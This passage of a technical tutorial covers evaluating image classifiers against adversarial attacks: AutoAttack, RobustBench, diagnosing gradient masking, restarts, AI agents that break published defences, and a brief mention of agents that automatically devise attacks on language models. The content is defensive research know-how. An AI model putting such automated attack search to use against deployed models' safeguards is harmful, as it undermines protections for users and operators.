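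In the finished cases, the exact distances were on average about 12% smaller than the attack's on both networks, and in many cases they were 30% or 40% smaller. For one image of a 9, the difference ranged from 21% to 47% across the targets. Gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled on a more distant one. A small first step in the right direction corrected this, but random first steps did not help much, so restarting an attack from random points does not guarantee that it will find the nearest example.

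The same data support using an attack to compare models on which it works equally well. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the attack's average distance from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3, and the average exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Both of the attack's averages were too large, but their ratio was almost right. However, adversarial training reduced the exact distance in 7 of the 35 cases.

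The 12% cannot be used as a correction for other attacks or networks. Carlini and colleagues measured it for an attack that minimises distance, on a network far smaller than any in normal use. The threshold loop should have a larger error, because it does not try to minimise distance and continues until it reaches a set confidence.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Since exact distances are out of reach for most models, researchers use a standard set of attacks as a minimum test. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from four attacks that tend to fail on different models:

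- Auto-PGD with untargeted cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits ratio, run towards the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- The fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change, run towards the same number of targets.
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

Each gradient run has 100 steps, and the user has no settings to tune. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks finds a mistake within the distance limit.

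Results on a model by Xiao and colleagues show why the mixture of attacks helps. The model classified 79.28% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the boundary attack did not reduce this accuracy at all. The two versions of Auto-PGD reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% that Xiao and colleagues had reported.

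Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Evaluating a defence may still require an attack designed specifically for it.

The results of the threshold loop and AutoAttack can be combined. If the loop finds a perturbation within the limit that makes the model mislabel an image AutoAttack failed to break, counting that image as broken lowers the measured robust accuracy and brings it closer to the true value.

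RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in four categories. The largest category, CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255, had 98 models, the newest from 2024. Their robust accuracy averaged 53.44%. The best model, a large network named MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, reached 75.28% and classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly.

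*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead names a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) as number one. That model has the same architecture and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so the ranking probably comes from an earlier state of the leaderboard. Small changes to the test also affect the result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out the boundary attack and used a quarter of the CIFAR images, and its accuracies were about half a point above the leaderboard's.

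The closest category to the threshold loop is CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 0.5, which had 20 models with an average robust accuracy of 76.36%. This limit is less demanding, so the higher average does not mean that these models are better. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. In Bunzel's comparison, the robust models in the largest category were on average 7.6 points less accurate on these images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. A report on robustness should therefore also give the accuracy without an attack.

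### Small distances and what people see

People may notice a change even when its L2 distance is small. On an MNIST digit, a distance of 1 can be a single black pixel turned white, which leaves a clear dot, or a change of about 9 grey levels in every pixel, which is much harder to notice. Tanay and colleagues call the choice between L2 and L∞ arbitrary, since neither measures what people perceive.

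A change can also be small by either measure and still alter what the image shows. This is most common with robust models. In the SVHN comparison, some attacked images for the original network looked like the target class. On an MNIST network trained with DDN, Rony and colleagues saw an attack turn a 0 into what looks like a 6. If a person would also read the attacked image as a 6, the model's answer is arguably right, and the image is no longer an adversarial example.

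Bartoldson and colleagues measured how often this happens on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including images it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can process images, labelled the attacked versions. The three people then labelled the originals, and their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked versions.

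An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the model. Most of the others showed no clear object.

If people correctly classified all the images that the model got right, they would score about 90% on the whole attacked test set. A model that classified images exactly as people do would then also score about 90%, so 100% is the wrong standard for this test. Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

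Three raters from one team are too few for a precise estimate, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so some are hard to recognise even before an attack. But Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments by Gaziv and colleagues in which small L2 changes also misled people on high-resolution ImageNet photographs, especially when the attacked network was robust.

Evaluators can check for this by showing people a random sample of attacked images, mixed with unaltered ones, and asking them to label each image. They can also show each attacked image beside its original and ask whether people see a difference. If many labels change, the distance limit is too large for the task. When comparing models, lowering the limit is better than removing individual images, because the images to remove would differ between models and the models would no longer be tested on the same set.

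## Finding out why an attack failed

When an attack with a distance limit fails, the image counts towards the model's robust accuracy. The attack may have failed because the model resists every change within that limit, or because the attack was broken. In both cases the output is an image that still has its original label, so a researcher has to look at how the attack ran to find out which happened.

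Failures of the threshold loop are easier to diagnose because the loop has no distance limit. Every valid image is within its reach, including real test images of class t that the model classifies correctly. If a run never changes the label to t, the attack is at fault, and the result is not evidence of robustness. A robust model should increase the distance the loop needs, not stop it from succeeding. Missing the confidence threshold is not necessarily the attack's fault, because some models cannot reach 0.95 confidence on any image.

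A test that needs no gradients can confirm this. Bisecting the straight line between the original image x and a real image that the model classifies as t gives a point where the prediction becomes t. That point is usually a visible blend of the two images, so it is a poor adversarial example. But if the loop fails, or finds the change of label farther from x than that point, the fault lies in the loop.

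### How gradients mislead an attack

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help an attack find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masking caused by their design. New attacks reduced the accuracy of four of these to 0% and of two others to 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which did not rely on masking, kept 47%.

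**Non-differentiable parts** are common in defences that process an image before classifying it. Rounding, for example, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation through it returns nothing useful. Athalye and colleagues' remedy is to run the real operation in the forward pass but use the derivative of a similar, smooth function in the backward pass. If the processing changes the image only slightly, the smooth function can simply be the identity:

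```
u ← preprocess(x_adv)
g ← gradient of m at u
x_adv ← clip(x_adv + α · g/‖g‖₂, 0, 1)
```

The loop that optimises for a saved 8-bit file already works this way, with rounding as the processing step. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using the smooth function in the forward pass too is a mistake, because that version did not work at all against one of the nine defences.

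**Randomness** can make an attack fail when a defence crops, resizes or otherwise changes each input at random. Each gradient is computed for one random draw, but the next evaluation uses a different one. Averaging the gradient over many draws addresses this by estimating the gradient of the model's average output. If the useful part of each gradient has length 1 and the random part has length 10, the cosine similarity between a single gradient and the useful direction is 0.10. Averaging 100 independent draws shrinks the random part to about 1 and raises the similarity to 0.71.

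Randomness in the model can also end the loop before the attack has really succeeded, because the `while` line tests the confidence on only one draw. If an image reaches 0.95 on only 1% of draws, a loop that stays near it for 100 steps has a 63% chance of stopping there. The stopping test should use the average confidence over many fresh draws.

**Very deep computation** arises when a defence cleans an image by running a network or an optimiser over it many times. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds. If each round halves the gradient, 100 rounds shrink it by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which makes it too small for fp32 code to calculate its length. Athalye and colleagues avoid the repeated computation by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the cleaning step leaves unchanged. The attack adjusts z and differentiates through h and the classifier, but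 not through the cleaning.

Researchers still run into these problems. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites two examples from 2025. Li and others found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight on its robustness term. Kassis and others found that the apparent robustness of defences that use an image generator to remove adversarial changes collapsed once the attack used correct gradients and enough random draws.

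### Peaks below the threshold

An attack can also fail when its gradients are correct. If the target's probability has a local maximum of 0.70 and would reach 0.97 only at a more distant image, the loop keeps stepping around that maximum until it reaches its step cap.

Shortening the steps makes a failed run succeed when the peak is above the threshold, but here it only brings the image closer to 0.70. If the margin settles at nearly the same value with α and with α/10, the attack has probably found a local maximum or stalled at the edge of the valid range. In both cases, it needs a different start or objective rather than more steps.

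### Six indicators of failure

Pintor and colleagues turned the common failures into six tests that code can run automatically.

| Failure | Test | Numerical setting | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Any of 10 images | Approximate the derivative, or avoid the unstable calculation |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes sharply close to the image | 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001; average change of at least 10% | Average the loss over random draws or nearby points |
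| Success not returned | The last image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | None | Keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss is still improving at the end | Last 10 steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more or longer steps |
| Attack on the wrong model | The image fools a substitute but not the defended model | None | Attack the complete defence |
| Failure without a distance limit | The attack fails even with the limit removed | Any of 10 images | Change the objective |

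The tests for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions come before the main attack, because attacking thousands of images with a useless gradient would be pointless. The next three tests use the main attack's results. If none of the earlier tests explains the failure, the last test removes the distance limit.

The exact value of the 10% cutoff for unstable predictions matters little, because the average change was 41% for one masked model and 100% for another, but no more than about 3% for the models without unstable gradients. The test divides by the loss at the original image, so a loss near zero can exaggerate a harmless change. For the threshold loop, the absolute change in the margin is safer to check. In the linear model worked by hand, moving 0.001 can change the margin by at most 0.004, so a change of 0.5 would be an obvious fault.

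The test for incomplete optimisation detects only attacks that are still making progress. If the best loss falls from 10 to 2 over a run, and 0.4 of that fall comes in the last ten steps, those steps account for 5% of the improvement and the test flags the run. An attack stuck at a poor local maximum of the target probability has stopped improving, so the test does not flag it.

The loop avoids one of these failures by returning the image as soon as its confidence reaches 0.95, so it cannot lose an image that met the threshold. The versions of PGD that Pintor and colleagues found in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image even when an earlier one had succeeded. The loop can still make a milder form of this mistake if the label changes and then changes back without confidence ever reaching 0.95, but storing the whole path prevents this.

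Because the loop has no distance limit, every run also serves as the sixth test. The loop can still fail in the other ways, because its two lines don't check for zero gradients, unfinished runs, randomness or a missing part of the defence.

### What the fixes changed

Pintor and colleagues applied the tests to a set of defences. Other researchers had already shown that most of the original evaluations of these defences were wrong. Each result below comes from 100 images, so one percentage point is one image. The Auto-PGD column gives the lower of two robust accuracies, one obtained with the cross-entropy loss and the other with the difference-of-logits ratio loss.

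| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| JPEG compression with a reverse sigmoid layer | 74% | 51% | 1% |

**k-winners-take-all** keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps from one point to the next. The original attack also discarded adversarial examples it had found for 23% of the images. The repaired attack kept its best result, took more steps and averaged the loss over 2,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. Even 50 such steps take 100,000 gradients per image. Two indicators still fired after these repairs, so the true robust accuracy may be below 9%.

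Random input transformations produced the same three faults: unstable predictions, lost successes and too few steps. Averaging over 200 samples, keeping the best image and running more steps removed all the apparent robustness. Auto-PGD, which did not average over the randomness, left 12%.

The designers' attack on the diverse ensemble failed because they ran PGD for only ten steps. Running it for 100 steps reduced the ensemble's robust accuracy to zero. The test for incomplete optimisation was bound to detect this, because it measures progress over the last ten steps, which include all the progress of a ten-step attack.

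JPEG compression is not differentiable, so the original evaluation attacked the network without compression and then tested the images on the full defence. It used DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary, and 78% of the images fooled the unprotected network but not the defended one. Auto-PGD goes further past the boundary, but when Pintor and colleagues transferred its images in the same way, the defended model still classified 51% correctly. The repaired attack approximated the derivative of the whole defence and maximised the confidence of the mistake, which reduced accuracy to 1%. The tested model also had a layer designed to mislead gradients, so this result does not measure the weakness of JPEG compression alone.

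Pintor and colleagues warn that passing all six tests does not prove that a model is robust, because the tests, like software tests, detect only known faults. Two evaluations that the team considered sound triggered none of the tests. One was of an ordinary network that kept 0% accuracy under attack, and the other was of an adversarially trained network that kept 48%.

Auto-PGD failed against six published robust models even with the distance limit removed, on between two and ten of the ten images tested for each model. These failures must come from the attack, because the model always labels some valid image differently. They do not show how far the published robust accuracies are from the true values, because Pintor and colleagues did not repeat these evaluations with a better objective.

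The clearest case is the confidence-calibrated model of Stutz and colleagues, which kept 90% accuracy under Auto-PGD and triggered the indicator on all ten images. Stutz and colleagues had found far more errors in models of this kind with their own attacks, which used many restarts and a different objective.

### Restarts and other starting points

A single starting point can miss most of the adversarial examples around an image. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested this on networks trained with logit squeezing, which penalises large logits, or clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of two training images. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images with an L∞ limit of 0.3.

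| Attack | Clean logit pairing | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 | 62.4% | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| PGD, 200 steps of about 0.2 | 29.1% | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| The same, with 10,000 restarts | 4.1% | 5.0% | 88.0% |
| SPSA, 200 steps | 44.8% | 54.1% | 92.9% |

Taking more and longer steps lowered the logit-squeezing model's accuracy by about 32 points, and restarts lowered it by another 34. The same changes lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by 2.5 and 4.7 points. A large drop after restarts is therefore a warning sign, because it shows that the result depends heavily on where the attack starts.

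Targeted attacks can also fail because their settings are too weak. Mosbach and colleagues attacked a model that its designers had released as robust, using random target classes on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. The model's accuracy was 31.8% under the default PGD settings, 10.0% with more and larger steps, and 3.6% with 100 restarts.

The number of restarts needed depends on how likely each one is to succeed. If each random start has a 1% chance of leading to an adversarial example, it takes 299 restarts to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the chance is 0.1%, it takes 2,995. Few researchers have enough compute to do this for every image, but they can run many restarts on a small sample and see whether the later ones still succeed on images where the earlier ones failed.

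A random start increases the threshold loop's final distance because the added noise stays in the image. A fixed-budget attack does not have this drawback. If the noise has L2 length 0.5 and is perpendicular to the path in the linear model, the distance to 0.95 confidence grows from 1.472 to √(1.472² + 0.5²) = 1.555. Bisecting towards the original image does not remove this increase. Restarts are best for finding out whether an attack can succeed, while an attack that minimises distance, such as DDN or the fast minimum-norm attack, can shorten the result.

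The attack can also start from real images of the target class. These are already on the far side of the decision boundary, so the attack cannot get stuck at a peak near the original image before it crosses. Several such images are worth trying, because each may lead to a different part of the boundary.

### Comparing different attacks

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

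- A single step does more damage than many steps.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with full access to the model.
- An attack with no distance limit does not always succeed.
- Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger limit does not increase the success rate.

None of these identifies the cause. For instance, in Rajhans and Khawarev's experiments, one step worked better than ten because the ten steps together were too short to reach the limit.

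SPSA, one of the attacks Mosbach and colleagues tested, estimates a gradient from the model's outputs at many random points near the image. The logit-squeezing model's accuracy was 54.1% under SPSA and 70.6% under default PGD, so SPSA would have exposed the faulty evaluation. But the true robust accuracy was at most 5.0%. A gradient-free attack can therefore reveal a problem without measuring its size, and finding nothing new is only weak reassurance. RobustBench automatically flags a model when Square Attack, which is also gradient-free, finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks do.

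Adversarial examples from another model provide a similar check. Zou and colleagues used it on networks they had trained by reinforcement learning, whose attack gradients often point in opposite directions from one step to the next. Such a network had 48.84% accuracy on examples made using its own gradients, but only 8.29% on examples made on an ordinary network with the same architecture. It was therefore vulnerable to adversarial examples that attacks using its own gradients did not find.

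AutoAttack's first component, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, also removed most of the apparent advantage, leaving accuracy at 16.71% with reinforcement learning and 15.42% with ordinary training. When adversarial training was added to both, the reinforcement-learning network kept 32.41% accuracy against all four AutoAttack components and the ordinary network kept 19.55%, which suggests that some of the difference was real. However, the reinforcement-learning network still showed gradient masking. Examples made on the ordinary adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy to 22.56%, while examples made on the network itself lowered it only to 46.91%.

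Different attacks usually give closer results on established robust models, but the differences can still affect rankings. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for robust ImageNet models on 1,000 images with an L∞ limit of 4/255. For 11 of these models, accuracy after 100 steps of PGD was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher than under AutoAttack. A wide ResNet was more accurate than a small vision transformer under PGD (48.4% against 46.0%), but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% against 43.1%).

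### What the path can show

The stored path shows how an attack progressed, but a smooth path does not prove that the model is weak, and an erratic path does not prove that its gradients are masked. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20 steps of PGD on three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. One network was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially with L∞ limits of 0.1 and 0.2.

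| Training limit | Accuracy at limit 0.1 | Accuracy at limit 0.2 | Gradient similarity at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.0% | 8.4% | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 75.3% | 68.2% | 0.20 |

The two adversarially trained networks had nearly the same average loss curves, and their final losses differed by only 0.052. Durgule concludes that the number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguishes models of different robustness, and that loss curves do not.

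The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Durgule recorded the curves at a limit of 0.1, where the two networks are almost equally robust and similar curves are unsurprising. The large difference in accuracy appears only at 0.2. The failure steps also come from the 0.1 attack. About 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images survive the stronger version of that attack, which limits how far apart the two distributions can be.

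The network that kept far more accuracy at 0.2 had less consistent gradients, so low gradient similarity alone does not prove that robustness is false. That network's robustness may still be false, though, because Durgule measured the 68.2% using PGD with three restarts and no gradient-free attack. In the reinforcement-learning study, the transferred examples are much stronger evidence of masking than the unstable gradients.

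For the threshold loop, the number of steps to failure adds little information beyond the measured distance at which the label changes. Step counts can be compared between models only if α is the same.

### AI agents as evaluators

Diagnosing a failed attack takes expertise, and researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. The agent receives a defence's code and must produce 1,000 attacked images within a distance limit. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. The score depends only on the images, so a faulty attack earns no credit.

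The agent worked in four stages. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. A single gradient step worked on 13, and a full iterated attack worked on 11. In one failed case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable operation's gradient with the sum of the input pixels. The code ran without an error, but the gradient gave no useful direction. When the gradients were misleading, the agent never found the right fix.

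The results improved within months. The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the teaching examples. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences, compared with 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two did almost equally well on the teaching examples. Much of the difficulty therefore came from old and untidy research code.

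By 2026, agents could reliably carry out a prescribed evaluation. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave agents a written specification for testing medical prediction models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, and the older GPT-4o completed 11. The task tested the agents' ability to follow instructions, so it didn't show whether they could work out why an attack had failed.

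Agents can also invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, coded and tested attacks on language models, and the best attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *Claudini* recommends this kind of automated search as a minimum test for any new defence.

### A checklist in working order

1. Run one unaltered image through the complete defence several times. If the outputs differ, either the defence is random or the code has left on a training feature such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.
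2. Compute the gradient of the log-odds margin on ten images. If it is zero or causes an error, find the part of the model responsible and approximate its derivative.
3. Take one very short step and compare the actual rise in the margin with the predicted rise, α‖g‖₂. Then measure the margin at 100 nearby points. If it jumps, average the gradient over random draws or nearby points.
4. Run the loop on ten images without a distance limit. Every label should change to t. If one does not, check for blocked pixels, then try another objective or start from a real image of class t.
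5. Attack the full set and store the margin, label, distance and gradient length at every step.
6. Test the returned images on the complete defence, using fresh random draws if it is random. Search the stored paths for successes that the code did not return.
7. Sort the failed runs by their last steps. If the margin is still rising, allow more steps. If it jumps up and down, halve α. If it has settled below the threshold, use a new start.
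8. Repeat the attack with half the step size and twice the step cap. Keep adjusting until the success rate and distances hardly change.
9. Add random restarts on a sample of images, and continue for as long as they break new ones.
10. Run a gradient-free attack and test adversarial examples from another model. If either breaks many images that the gradient attack missed within the same limit, go back to step 2.
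11. For each image, keep the smallest distance that any attack found. Report the settings, the number of restarts and every failure that remains unexplained.
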